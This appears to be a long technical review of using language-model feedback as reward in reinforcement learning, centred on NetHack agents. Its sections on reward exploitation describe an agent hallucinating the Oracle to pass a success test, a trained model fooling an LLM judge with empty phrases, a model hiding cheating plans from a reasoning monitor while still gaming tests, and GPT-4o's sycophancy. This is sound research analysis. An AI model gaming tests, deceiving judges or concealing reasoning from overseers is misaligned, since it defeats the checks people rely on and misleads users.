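Reward functions written as code matched the preference-based reward only when a strong model wrote them with the help of either an example of expert behaviour or information about how the environment works. GPT-4o achieved almost nothing without this help, and Llama 3 reached only 10% with it. The three best results are too close to rank, given their margins of error.

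It is unclear which results the 72% figure for preferences covers. Elsewhere in the study, the same method succeeded only 15% of the time on the sweeping task because PaliGemma didn't understand the images well. If the 72% is an average over all three tasks and includes that result, the method must have succeeded almost every time on the other two, since (100 + 100 + 15)/3 is just under 72. Otherwise, the figure probably comes from PaliGemma after extra training on about 100 images with captions written by GPT-4o, which greatly improved the sweeping results. In that case, the preferences also depended on a little help from a stronger model.

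Which method is easier to use therefore depends on the environment. A simulator can report exact positions, and its builder can explain how it works, so code is a natural choice there. Ni, Lu and Cai later found much the same split between code and preferences in robot experiments. For a robot in an ordinary kitchen, or a game with no access to its internal data, preferences are easier to use.

A reward program can also run without any obvious error and still reward the wrong thing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) proposes training an agent briefly on the generated reward, running automated checks for known kinds of failure, and having the language model revise its program using the results. The program is given the agent's position, what it is carrying and a text description of events, so this approach helps with faulty code but not with missing information.

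### One reward for each skill

Motif gives the agent a single reward for the whole game. This works as long as most good events help with any goal, but a task such as finding a shopkeeper and selling something requires different behaviour at different times. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov and colleagues trained a separate behaviour for each of five skills and had a language model write the code that switches between them.

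Training the skills takes four steps. A person first describes each skill in a sentence or two, and Motif's method turns each description into its own reward model, with the hero's statistics added to the messages. Next, a larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, writes short functions that determine when each skill may start and when it must stop. The Merchant, for example, can start only if a shopkeeper is nearby. The same model then writes a program that chooses skills during training, following a person's outline: explore each level, work down to a maximum depth, come back up, and trade or visit an altar whenever possible. Finally, reinforcement learning trains one neural network to perform all five skills, with an extra input indicating which skill is active.

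The agent receives no task reward or game score during this training. Klissarov and colleagues set the reward to zero for events below the 85th percentile, or the 95th for the Discoverer, which is stricter than the median cutoff used in Motif.

A person gives the agent a new task by describing it in words. The 405-billion-parameter model then writes a new program for choosing skills. It also writes a small simulation to test the program, and can revise its work up to three times. The skills need no further training.

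The benchmark has six basic tasks. In three, the agent must reach the Gnomish Mines (a side branch of the dungeon), Minetown (deeper in that branch), or Delphi (the level where the Oracle lives). The other three count how many transactions the agent completes with shopkeepers, how many items it gets a price for, and how many it checks for curses at an altar.

| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif, trained for the task | Task reward plus game score |
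|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Reach Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Transactions | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Items priced | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Items checked for curses | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 |

MaestroMotif did best on all six tasks, even though the agents in the other two columns needed several GPU-days of training for each one. When Llama played the game directly, it reached the Mines in 0.1% of games and achieved nothing else.

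Three longer tasks combined several goals. In one, the agent had to find the Gnomish Mines, get hungry, eat something there, return to the main dungeon and reach Delphi. MaestroMotif succeeded in 7.9% of games on this task, and in 24.8% and 7.1% on the other two. The rival methods that work from a written description never completed any of the three. A single reward struggles because a step that is right early on, such as entering the Mines, is wrong later. The generated program only has to track which goals the agent has reached.

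MaestroMotif's prompts contain much more human knowledge than Motif's, so Klissarov and colleagues gave Motif and the Llama player the same information. It didn't help them much, and Motif still reached the Mines in only 9% of games and Delphi in 1.7%. The division into skills therefore seems to matter more than the extra information.

When each skill trained in separate games, most improved little on their own rewards. When the skills alternated within a game, the simple ones developed first and then took the hero to places where it could practise the harder ones. The Merchant skill, for example, needs another skill to find a shop before it can learn to trade.

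People still do much of the planning. The researchers chose both the skills and the benchmark, and two of the five skills match the tasks with shopkeepers and altars. In the published prompt for the hunger task, they tell the model how the Mines connect to the main dungeon, which existing functions to use for travelling between them, and that activating the Discoverer in the Mines will find food. Klissarov and colleagues also note that the agent can do only what its skills can be combined to produce, so a task involving spell-casting, for example, might require someone to design a new skill.

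In the benchmark, agents trained to maximise the score, including some that imitated expert play, rarely did any of the things on this list, which experienced players consider ordinary milestones of the early game. Motif's agents weren't much better at them, even with a prompt written for each task. Motif's earlier success against score-trained agents therefore clears only a fairly low bar for good play, and is a long way from winning the game.

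### Evidence from outside NetHack

The main NetHack results come from a small group of researchers. Martin Klissarov is the first author of Motif, the comparison of reward types, and MaestroMotif, although the researchers who built ONI, a later system, reran Motif's published code. Tests in other environments help show whether the method works without NetHack's convenient messages and whether other people can get it to work.

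*LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Quadros, Silva and Alves, 2025) tested a related method in DoorKey, another small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal. The language model, Llama 3.2, received a list of the objects in view and rated from 0 to 10 how much the new state helped with the goal, instead of comparing events. The program saved each answer and reused it when the same description came up again, so in a world this simple it didn't have to query the model at every step. The agent also received a novelty bonus.

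On average, agents trained on both the language model's scores and the novelty bonus did better than agents trained on the novelty bonus alone, typically earning rewards of 0.3 to 0.4 compared with 0.2 to 0.3. But Quadros and colleagues ran each version only three times, and the differences between runs were much larger than the difference between the averages, which could easily be luck. One of the three agents with the language model learned almost nothing. The best of the six agents had no language model and regularly earned more than 0.6. The experiment also didn't include an agent trained on the language model's scores alone, so it can't show what the scores achieve by themselves.

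*What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) includes a more direct test, which used a rebuilt version of Motif as a baseline for a different method. A language model compared segments of an agent's behaviour, and a reward model learned from those labels with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. On held-out comparisons, the reward model predicted the language model's choice 50.2% of the time, no better than chance. Its reward was effectively noise, so the agent had nothing to learn from it.

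Differences between this rebuilt version and the original may explain the failure. Motif's reward model reads the same short message as the annotator, so it can learn which phrases are usually preferred. The rebuilt one had to infer the reason for each preference from the observations, which is much harder if the annotator's reasoning depends on the task. In one sample answer, the language model rated a segment lower because the agent tried to pick up an object when its task was only to go somewhere. If the reward model can't distinguish between tasks, the same action will count in a segment's favor in some labels and against it in others, and the scores will tend to cancel out. Inconsistent labels or too few of them could have had the same effect.

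Together with the robot experiments of Wang, Ni and their colleagues, these tests cover grid worlds, a few web pages, a word game and a few simulated robot tasks. Most are short, and all run in software, where a failed attempt does no damage. The failure in *What Is Worth Representing?* suggests a quick safeguard, which is to check how well the reward model predicts held-out labels before training an agent on it for days. For Motif, Klissarov and colleagues report only that the loss on such labels levelled off, so there is no accuracy figure from NetHack to compare with the 50.2%.

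## How agents exploit the reward

Agents trained on both Motif's reward and the task reward completed the oracle task about 30% of the time. No earlier agent had made real progress on this task without examples of expert play. But Klissarov and colleagues found that the agents almost never went past the first level of the dungeon, even though the Oracle is several levels further down.

### How the agent passed the success test

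According to *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* (D'Oro, 2023), the environment marks the task of finding the Oracle as complete and gives the reward when the Oracle's symbol is in a square near the agent's own symbol on the map.

This test works as long as the map shows what is really there. When the hero hallucinates, NetHack draws nearby monsters as other, randomly chosen creatures. A newt beside the hero can look like a yeti on one screen and the Oracle on another. If it looks like the Oracle, the agent passes the test.

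The agent learned to bring this about. It stays alive for thousands of steps until it meets a yellow mold, a fungus that causes hallucinations when eaten. It kills the mold and eats the corpse straight away. Then it finds another monster and stands next to it instead of fighting as it normally would. The monster's appearance keeps changing until it happens to match the Oracle's.

In the paper, the last step is risky because the monster may kill the hero before it takes on the Oracle's appearance. A reader of D'Oro's post doubted that this step could succeed so often. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so with one random draw per turn, the hero would have to stand next to a monster for about 137 turns to have a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and few beginners' heroes would survive that long.

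One of Motif's two lead authors re-examined the agent's behaviour and found that pressing Enter changes the hallucination without any game time passing. The agent can therefore press Enter repeatedly without the monster ever getting a turn to attack. At one chance in 385 per press, it has an even chance of seeing the Oracle within 267 presses and a 95% chance within about 1,150. The 30% success rate therefore probably depends more on how often the agent meets a yellow mold before dying than on luck in the final step.

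The agent found this trick by trial and error during reinforcement learning. The idea didn't come from Llama 2, which had finished labelling messages before the agent started to train. But the learned reward may have encouraged the agent to eat the yellow mold. Two of the 22 top-ranked messages that Klissarov and colleagues published are questions about whether the hero wants to eat a corpse, one of a rothe and one of a sewer rat. The same question about a yellow mold would probably score well too, so the agent may have received a small reward when it started to eat.

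D'Oro calls the behaviour wireheading, which usually means that an agent tampers with the source of its reward instead of doing the task. The name fits fairly well, because the agent corrupted the map that the reward program reads, though it didn't change the program itself.

### How much a success is worth

The weights on the two rewards help explain why the agent kept using the trick after finding it. After weighting, a success adds 500 to the reward and a good new message adds about 0.2, a nominal ratio of 2,500 to 1.

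The ratio of 2,500 is an upper limit. Many reinforcement-learning programs cap large rewards and nearly all discount later ones, and either could make the real ratio smaller. The training command that Klissarov and colleagues published with their code sets neither a cap nor a discount factor, so both take the training software's defaults. The two "clip" values in the paper's list of settings limit how far the agent's policy and value estimates change in an update, not the size of the reward.

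Capping and discounting could each have a large effect. The command multiplies all rewards by 0.1, which turns the 500 for a success into 50 and the 0.2 for a good message into 0.02. If the software then capped rewards at 10, for example, the ratio between the two would fall from 2,500 to 500. With a discount factor of 0.999, a success 5,000 steps away is worth 500 × 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 3.4, before scaling, the same as 17 good messages now.

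An agent that is already hallucinating next to a monster still gets more reward from a success than from seeing more messages. A success ends the game, so the agent gives up any further rewards for messages. But 100 new messages at 0.2 each would add only 20 before discounting, and repeats would add little more because of the count. The success gives a reward of 500 within a few hundred steps, or 100 with the cap in the example.

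None of this explains how the agent discovered the trick, because it learns only from the reward for messages until its first success.

### A reworded prompt and a repaired test

Klissarov and colleagues found that rewording the annotator's prompt completely changed the agents' behaviour. The reworded prompt refers to "messages" instead of "descriptions", asks Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty, and asks which message is more likely to show improvement towards the goal. It keeps the default prompt's sentence about monsters, gold and stairs. Yet agents trained on the resulting labels, together with the task reward, went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle.

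This would have been hard to predict from the two prompts. Klissarov and colleagues attribute it to the wording changing the labels, which changes the reward and, in turn, what the agent learns. They don't identify which labels made the difference.

One possible explanation is that the agent tends to stick with whichever kind of success it finds first. Suppose one set of labels gives slightly higher scores to messages about stairs, and the other to messages about corpses. An agent trained on the first set may reach the Oracle before it eats a yellow mold, while an agent trained on the second may eat the mold first. After a few successes, the large task reward reinforces whatever the agent did to get them. In the score task, the agent can earn a little more in many ways, which may be why the same rewording made no significant difference there.

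The comparison involves only two prompts, so it can't show how often a change of wording produces an honest agent. It also isn't clear how consistent the behaviour is across training runs with the same prompt. An average success rate of 30% over ten runs could mean that every run succeeds in about a third of its games, or that three runs nearly always succeed and seven never do. In the second case, chance events early in training may matter as much as the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues published the training curves of individual runs with their code, so other researchers could check this.

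The trick also makes it harder to interpret the finding that agents succeeded more consistently on the oracle task when the largest version of Llama 2 was the annotator. That experiment used the default prompt and the original success test, so the better annotator may mainly have made the agent cheat more reliably.

Klissarov and colleagues then fixed the test with a version called oracle-sober, in which the agent succeeds only if it stands next to the Oracle and isn't hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards could still solve this version, though less often than the original. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone did slightly better than the baselines. So the method can lead an agent to the real Oracle, but the original 30% success rate overstates how often it does. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that telling the annotator which branch of the dungeon to prefer would improve the result,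 but they didn't test this.

The 30% result looked like a breakthrough until someone watched the agent play. The fix was then easy to write and required one extra condition.

### Did combining the rewards cause the problem?

Klissarov and colleagues see the oracle case as an example of a general phenomenon, which they call misalignment by composition. They define it as bad behaviour that emerges when an agent optimises a combination of rewards, each of which leads to good behaviour when optimised alone. Their results fit this description, at least on the surface:

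| Reward used in training | Success test | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | Original | Learns nothing and never succeeds |
| Motif's reward alone | Original | Explores, fights and survives, but doesn't find the Oracle |
| Both, default prompt | Original | Hallucinates the Oracle and succeeds about 30% of the time |
| Both, reworded prompt | Original | Goes down the dungeon to find the real Oracle |
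| Both, default prompt | Repaired | Finds the real Oracle, but succeeds less often |

The weak point is the first row, where an agent trained on the task reward alone behaves harmlessly because it never receives any reward and so learns nothing. D'Oro acknowledges this when he describes the two separate behaviours as aligned, "either an incompetent or a competent one". But the behaviour of an agent that has learned nothing can't show whether its reward is safe to optimise. The task reward is 50 whether the Oracle is real or hallucinated, so it was already flawed before anyone added Motif's reward.

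Two rewards can each work well alone but produce bad behaviour when combined. Suppose a chatbot can reply in three ways, and one reward measures detail while another measures warmth. A plain, thorough reply scores 10 for detail and 0 for warmth, a short, kind reply scores 0 and 10, and a long, flattering reply scores 7 and 7. Training on detail alone produces the thorough reply, and training on warmth alone produces the kind one. Training on the sum produces the flattering reply, because it totals 14 and the others total 10. Unlike in the oracle case, the combination itself causes the problem, since even a perfect optimiser would behave well with either reward alone.

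In the oracle case, a perfect optimiser of the task reward alone might well choose the hallucination if it was quicker or safer than the journey to the Oracle. The learned reward taught the agent to survive for thousands of steps and kill what it met, and the agent needed both skills to exploit the flaw.

Researchers could test this reading by training an agent on Motif's reward until it plays competently, then continuing with the task reward alone. If the agent still learns to hallucinate the Oracle, competence and a flawed test are enough to produce the exploit, and the two rewards don't have to be added together. Klissarov and colleagues don't report such an experiment. They did roughly the reverse by repairing the test and keeping both rewards, which left the agent no way to cheat.

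Their claim is still partly right. Testing each reward separately would have missed the problem, because the flaw in one reward became visible only when another made the agent more capable. Anything else that makes an agent more capable, such as a better annotator, a longer training run or a larger network, could also expose a flaw. A reward that has caused no trouble with a weak agent may therefore have a flaw that the agent can't yet exploit.

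The learned reward gave the agent general competence, but its details also influenced which solution the agent found. The reworded prompt also produced a competent agent, and that agent looked for the real Oracle under the same flawed test. Still, the details of the learned reward didn't create the bad solution. "Composition" fairly describes how the behaviour came about, but it is misleading about which part needed fixing.

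D'Oro suspects the phenomenon will be more common in chatbots, because their developers often train them on several rewards that may conflict. That is plausible, and the example of the three replies shows how it could happen. But the NetHack result isn't strong evidence for it, because the rewards in the oracle task didn't conflict in that way.

The case is now a well-known anecdote, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their builders. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts, and the rest come from public sources such as papers and interviews. The paper's summary mentions an algorithm that sought out hallucinations "to feign success in video games". The agent earned the reward, and nothing in its training distinguished the real Oracle from an imaginary one, so "feign" misleadingly suggests that it was pretending.

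In other respects, the general account given by Dharna and colleagues fits better than "misalignment by composition". They attribute failures of this kind to a reward that captured only part of what its designers wanted, which puts the fault in the success test. Their collection of 26 cases shows that such behaviour turns up in many areas of machine learning. They also argue that it shows the behaviour is common, but the cases were chosen because they were surprising, so they can't show how often it happens.

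### When the learned reward is at fault

A reward model trained on a language model's preferences can have flaws of its own. In a 2024 study of sequential decision making, Klissarov and colleagues could replace Motif's count with an instruction to avoid repetition only if they also gave the reward model earlier observations and new labels.

A reward based only on the current observation is the same on the first visit to a good situation as on the hundredth. The annotator may prefer less repetition, but the reward model can't reflect that preference without access to earlier observations.

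Klissarov and colleagues think fresh labels matter because the agent's policy changes so often during training that its behaviour soon stops resembling the recordings made beforehand.

The appendix to the study contains some theory that supports this explanation. It treats the learned reward as an estimate h of how good each situation is, and divides the agent's shortfall from the best possible performance into three terms. One of them is the average of

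h(s′) − V*(s′)

where V*(s′) is the best total reward that the agent could really obtain from the situation s′, in a version of the task with the estimate built into the reward. The average covers the situations that the agent itself visits, not those in the recordings. A positive value means that the estimate is too optimistic about the places where the agent spends its time.

Suppose h is exactly right in 99% of recorded situations and too high by 10 in the remaining 1%. The average error on the recordings is 0.1, and a researcher checking the reward model would probably be satisfied. But training pushes the agent toward high rewards, and therefore toward the situations where h is too high. If the agent learns to spend half its time in them, the average error rises to 5, fifty times what it was on the recordings, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

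### Training too hard on an imperfect reward

When researchers keep optimising an imperfect reward, the agent's behaviour often improves at first and then gets worse, while the measured reward keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traced the pattern in language models.

True quality is hard to measure in such an experiment because people would have to rate the model's output at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model to get high scores from a proxy. The language model never trained on the gold scores, so the researchers could compare its proxy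 and gold scores as training went on.

They measured how far training had moved the language model with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to give an answer than the original model, averaged over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically. With d as the square root of this divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold score well:

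- Choosing the best of n answers: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

In each formula, α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later. In the formula for the best of n answers, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score rises to 1 at d = 2, falls to 0.75 at d = 3, and returns to 0 at d = 4. This formula always peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles both the highest gold score and the distance the model can move before the score starts to fall. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more labels, generally gave better gold scores.

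These curves are the standard picture of over-optimisation, but they cover only part of the problem with AI feedback. In Motif, the small reward network's preferences can differ from Llama 2's, and Llama 2's can differ from those of a good NetHack player. Gao and colleagues measured the first kind of difference, between a reward model and the judge that labelled its data, in an experiment where the judge was correct by definition. When the judge is a real language model, an agent can match the judge's preferences perfectly and still play badly.

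The judge can also supply the reward directly, without a small reward model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), lists this as one of three main ways to get a reward for training a language model, alongside reward models trained on preferences and fixed rules such as checking a mathematical answer. Using the judge directly avoids any errors from distillation, but the model in training can then exploit weaknesses in the judge itself.

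*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that was learning to solve problems while a second model judged whether its answers matched the reference answers. Training collapsed when the first model learned to write only a short opening phrase, such as "Thought process:", which the judge often accepted as correct although it contained no answer. Several other judge models also accepted such phrases, and sometimes even a single colon. Training a judge on empty answers labelled as wrong greatly reduced the problem, but it does not address weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

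Penalizing a model for what a judge flags can also train it to conceal what it is doing. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a second language model could detect it. When the researchers penalized reasoning that the second model flagged, the first model learned to leave out its plans but still cheated at a significant rate.

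As in the oracle case, the researchers combined a flawed task reward with a reward from a language model. The judge's penalty applied to the model's written reasoning, but the flaw was in the tests, so the easiest way to raise the total reward was to keep exploiting the tests and change the reasoning.

Dharna and colleagues conclude from their 2026 collection that systems built on large pretrained models still exploit their rewards, and that greater capability can make the existing failures worse. Newer judges are better too, so it isn't obvious whether the judge or the model in training gains more as both improve. But the model has an advantage because it can try millions of answers and needs to find only one kind that the judge overrates.

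### Ensembles, limits and early stopping

One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Yang and colleagues describe a method that takes a vote among the models, because any one model may be unreliable. A more cautious version uses the lowest score. Suppose five reward models give a message about a wall the scores 1.8, 0.1, 0.0, −0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.36 and the minimum is −0.2, so the agent gains little from an event that only one model overrates.

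An ensemble of reward models helps only if its members make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking in language models but didn't eliminate it, because sometimes all the members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. In Motif, five networks trained on Llama 2's labels would all learn Llama 2's mistakes. Labels from several unrelated language models would give more protection but cost several times as much.

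Another common remedy is to limit how far training can change the policy. Developers of chatbots usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward − λ × (KL divergence from the original model)

The penalty keeps the chatbot close to a model that already writes sensible text. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty let the language model reach a higher proxy score, but not a higher gold score, for a given KL divergence. In their experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

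The penalty is even less useful for Motif, because the agent starts out pressing keys more or less at random, so there is no sensible original policy to stay close to. Its learning algorithm, PPO, does limit how much the policy changes in each update. With Motif's settings, it stops reinforcing a change once an action has become about 10% more or less likely. But these changes accumulate, and after 50 increases of 10%, an action is 117 times as likely as it was at the start. Two billion steps in batches of 4,096 allow nearly half a million updates, so the limit makes training more stable but doesn't prevent any particular behaviour.

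Early stopping means ending training, or going back to an earlier version of the agent, when true performance starts to fall. It takes little effort and works against any kind of over-optimisation, as long as there is an independent measure of true performance. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, this measure was the gold score. A team training a chatbot might get one by asking people to rate its answers every few days.

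On the oracle task, the agent had learned to exploit the success rate, the obvious measure of its progress. A researcher who watched only that number would have seen steady improvement and kept going. Ensembles wouldn't have helped either, because even a perfect set of reward models for NetHack's messages would have left the success test unchanged. Klissarov and colleagues had to watch the agent play to find the problem.

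### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem occurred in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to the underlying model, GPT-4o, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and in May it published an account of what went wrong, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

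The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One of them added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

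Changes that each pass a test on their own can still fail when combined. Suppose training favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 0.4, and each of three changes reduces this margin by 0.15. Any one of them leaves a margin of 0.25, so the model stays honest. With all three, the margin is −0.05, so the model learns to flatter.

This is closer to true misalignment by composition than the oracle case, because the balance between the rewards mattered, but it still isn't a pure example. OpenAI acknowledges that users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the new reward probably favoured some flattery by itself. OpenAI also said only that the changes "may have" combined in this way, and published no experiments separating their effects.

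The new reward in the GPT-4o case also came from people, so the case shows that training can amplify biases in human ratings, just as it amplifies a language model's biases. It is not evidence that AI feedback is worse than human feedback, and a language model told to penalise flattery might even have helped.

OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. The trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the replies, so it favoured flattery for the same reason that thumbs-up ratings do.

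## Labelling during training, and how preferences drift

Motif's reward model is trained before the agent takes its first step and isn't updated afterward. The recordings used to train it came from agents that trained for at most a billion steps. Motif's own agents trained for two billion and sometimes scored twice as high, so they probably saw messages that were rare or missing in the recordings.

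The reward network can score a new message sensibly if it resembles a labelled one. The network is less reliable on "You are slowing down", which sounds harmless but can be the first sign that the hero is turning to stone. If the labelled pairs contain nothing similar, the score is little better than a guess.

In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues object to how Motif's recordings were made. The agents that produced them had learned from the game's score, a frequent reward, even though the recordings were also used for the staircase and oracle tasks. But an intrinsic reward is most useful where no frequent reward exists. Two of the five researchers had also worked on Motif.

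Their alternative, a system called ONI, needs no recordings. It labels the agent's own experience while the agent trains.

### Labelling while the agent plays

A language model is far too slow to keep up with a NetHack agent, so ONI runs the two on separate machines. One machine plays 480 games at once and trains the policy. The other runs Llama 3.1, in its 8-billion-parameter version, as a server that labels captions. In the simplest version, the process has five steps:

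1. The agent plays, and the training program reads the caption on each screen.
2. If a caption has no label yet, the program adds it to a queue.
3. The server takes the newest caption in the queue, labels it and sends the label back.
4. The program stores the label and uses it to update the reward.
5. Meanwhile, the agent keeps training on the current reward, plus the task reward if there is one.

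The system is asynchronous, so the agent never waits for the server. Without labelling, the training software runs about 32,000 game steps a second. With ONI, it runs about 30,000, or 26,000 if it also trains a reward model.

On an A100 GPU, the server labelled about 810,000 captions during a run of 2 billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours. It labelled about a dozen captions a second while the agent took about 28,000 steps, so it labelled captions for only about 0.04% of steps. The labels cover more of what the agent saw than that, because most NetHack screens have no message and common messages recur constantly. The server labels each caption once and reuses the label whenever the caption reappears.

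Zheng and colleagues chose the newest-first rule because it was simple, but it also suits an agent that changes during training. The server first labels the captions the agent has just encountered, and older ones may never be labelled. The researchers suggest instead choosing captions that the reward model is uncertain about, but leave that to future work.

### Three ways to use the labels

ONI comes in three versions, which differ in what they ask the annotator and how they turn its answers into a reward.

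| Version | Question for the annotator | Reward | Captions without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Is this event helpful? | 1 for yes, 0 for no | Always 0 |
| Classifier | Is this event helpful? | 1 if a small network puts the chance of "yes" above 50%, otherwise 0 | The network predicts an answer |
| Ranking model | Which of two events is better? | A score, if it is above average, otherwise 0 | The network predicts a score |

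The ranking model uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as Motif. All three versions also keep Motif's count of repeated messages.

The lookup table and the classifier can't represent how good an event is, so finding three gold pieces earns the same reward as finding three hundred. The ranking model can, in principle, reward these differently, which makes it the most general of the three.

The classifier matched Motif on the score task and on two of the three harder tasks, reaching the third level and reaching the fourth. It fell short of Motif on the other harder task, reaching the Oracle, but still did well. Each result is an average over five training runs. The lookup table came close behind the classifier, and the ranking model brought no significant gain. Agents trained on the learned reward alone were compared on experience level, dungeon level, gold collected and number of locations explored,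 and the classifier beat Motif on three of these four measures.

An agent can pass the oracle task by hallucinating the Oracle, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether it found her. Zheng and colleagues mention this flaw but kept the task for completeness. Motif's lead on the task may partly come from agents that hallucinated the Oracle.

It is a little surprising that ranking didn't help, because direct scores did much worse than preferences when Klissarov and colleagues compared reward types in NetHack. A yes-or-no question may be easier to answer consistently than a request for a score. ONI's yes-or-no prompt also contains four labelled examples, such as killing a goblin and gaining a level, whereas the ranking prompt has none. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that their agents see only the early part of the game, where a few kinds of message cover most of what matters.

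A much simpler baseline, which uses no language model labels, supports this. It represents each word as a list of numbers, adds up the numbers for the words in a caption, and rewards the agent according to how similar the total is to that of a sentence describing the goal. With Motif's count added, this reward did as well as Motif and ONI, or nearly so, on the main tasks. Recognising words related to gold, stairs and killing monsters may therefore be enough for most of what these experiments measure. Without the count, the baseline's success rate was zero on all three tasks tested.

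The baseline failed when a small change in wording reversed the goal. Zheng and colleagues gave it two opposite goals, one to collect gold without killing monsters and the other to kill monsters without collecting gold. The two sentences share most of their words, and the resulting agents behaved almost identically. Given the same goals, ONI's lookup table produced one agent that concentrated on gold and another that concentrated on fighting.

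### How many labels ONI needs

Zheng and colleagues also discarded labels at random before they reached the reward. When they kept only 1% of the labels, or about 8,000 at the server's usual speed, the lookup table's performance collapsed, while the classifier did about as well as before. With so few labels, the table gives no reward for most captions, but the classifier can generalise from similar captions that were labelled.

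Running the server on four GPUs instead of one produced considerably more labels, but this didn't significantly change performance either. At this stage of the game, most new labels probably repeat what the classifier has already learned.

The choice of captions mattered more than their number. For the ranking model, Zheng and colleagues tried keeping only one copy of each caption in the list they drew pairs from. The list levelled off at about 70,000 captions, and the agent failed to learn. When they kept every repeat, it learned normally. They suspect that the blank message caused the failure. It is by far the most common message in NetHack, but in a list without repeats it is one caption among 70,000 and appears in about one pair in 35,000. The reward model then has almost no information about the message that the agent sees most. If it scores blank messages too highly, the error affects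 a large part of every game.

These experiments show that Motif's method can work without ready-made recordings, but not that fresh labels are better than old ones. Researchers could test that by stopping updates to the classifier after, say, the first 200 million steps and checking whether the agent ends up worse. Zheng and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

### When the agent leaves the labelled data

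At least four things can make preferences drift from what the designers wanted. The agent may start doing things that the labelled data don't cover. The reward may change while the agent is learning from it. A new annotator may replace the old one. A model may also train on its own judgements and reinforce its own mistakes.

Lee and colleagues call the first problem staleness when it occurs in language models. Researchers usually train a reward model on replies the language model generated before reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning changes the replies, they become less like the ones the reward model was trained on, and its scores become less reliable, which can lead to over-optimisation.

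One remedy is to collect new labels and retrain the reward model periodically, but this takes time. Lee and colleagues removed the reward model and instead had a language model rate each new reply from 1 to 10 during training. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6 would give 7.2. People preferred this method's summaries to those from the usual method 60% of the time when the language models used for labelling were the same size.

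Lee and colleagues suggest staleness as part of the explanation, but their comparison doesn't isolate it. Direct ratings can't go stale in the same way, and they also avoid any errors a reward model makes in learning to imitate the annotator. A reward model trained on plenty of recent replies would still make those imitation errors, so a third group of summaries, produced using such a model, could have separated the two effects.

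The best evidence from outside chatbots comes from a 2024 experiment by Klissarov and colleagues. They trained NetHack agents without Motif's count, and the agents failed unless they got new labels during training. Motif itself does well with a fixed reward, perhaps because the count keeps the agent from spending most of its time on any event that the reward model scores too highly.

A reward can also stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tests a judge designed so that about 70% of the answers it rates 70% likely to be correct are correct. The researchers trained a small language model on the judge's rewards for 100 steps and compared those rewards with an answer key that the judge had never seen. On average, the reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout training. A more conventional judge built on the same model was 0.09 to 0.13 too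 low. Neither judge started over-rewarding the model during this short run, but a longer one would give the model more opportunity to find answers that the judge overrates.

### When the reward changes during training

Labelling during training keeps the reward up to date, but the same event can earn different amounts at different times. An agent that opens a hidden door early in an ONI run may get nothing because the event's caption is still waiting to be labelled. Later, the same caption may earn a reward of 1.

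Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the reward for an event stays the same. The agent uses past experience to estimate how much reward to expect from a situation, so a change in the reward makes some of that experience misleading. The agent has to unlearn the old estimate before it can act well on the new reward.

With ONI's ranking model, an event's reward can change even if its raw score doesn't. Motif calculates the average and standard deviation of its scores once, before the agent trains. ONI has no finished dataset, so it keeps updating both figures as the agent plays. Suppose killing a newt has a raw score of 1.0. Early on, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so the reward is (1.0 − 0.2)/0.8 = 1.0. Later, the agent encounters higher-scoring events more often, and the average rises to 1.1. The score for killing a newt is now below average, so ONI sets the reward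 to zero.

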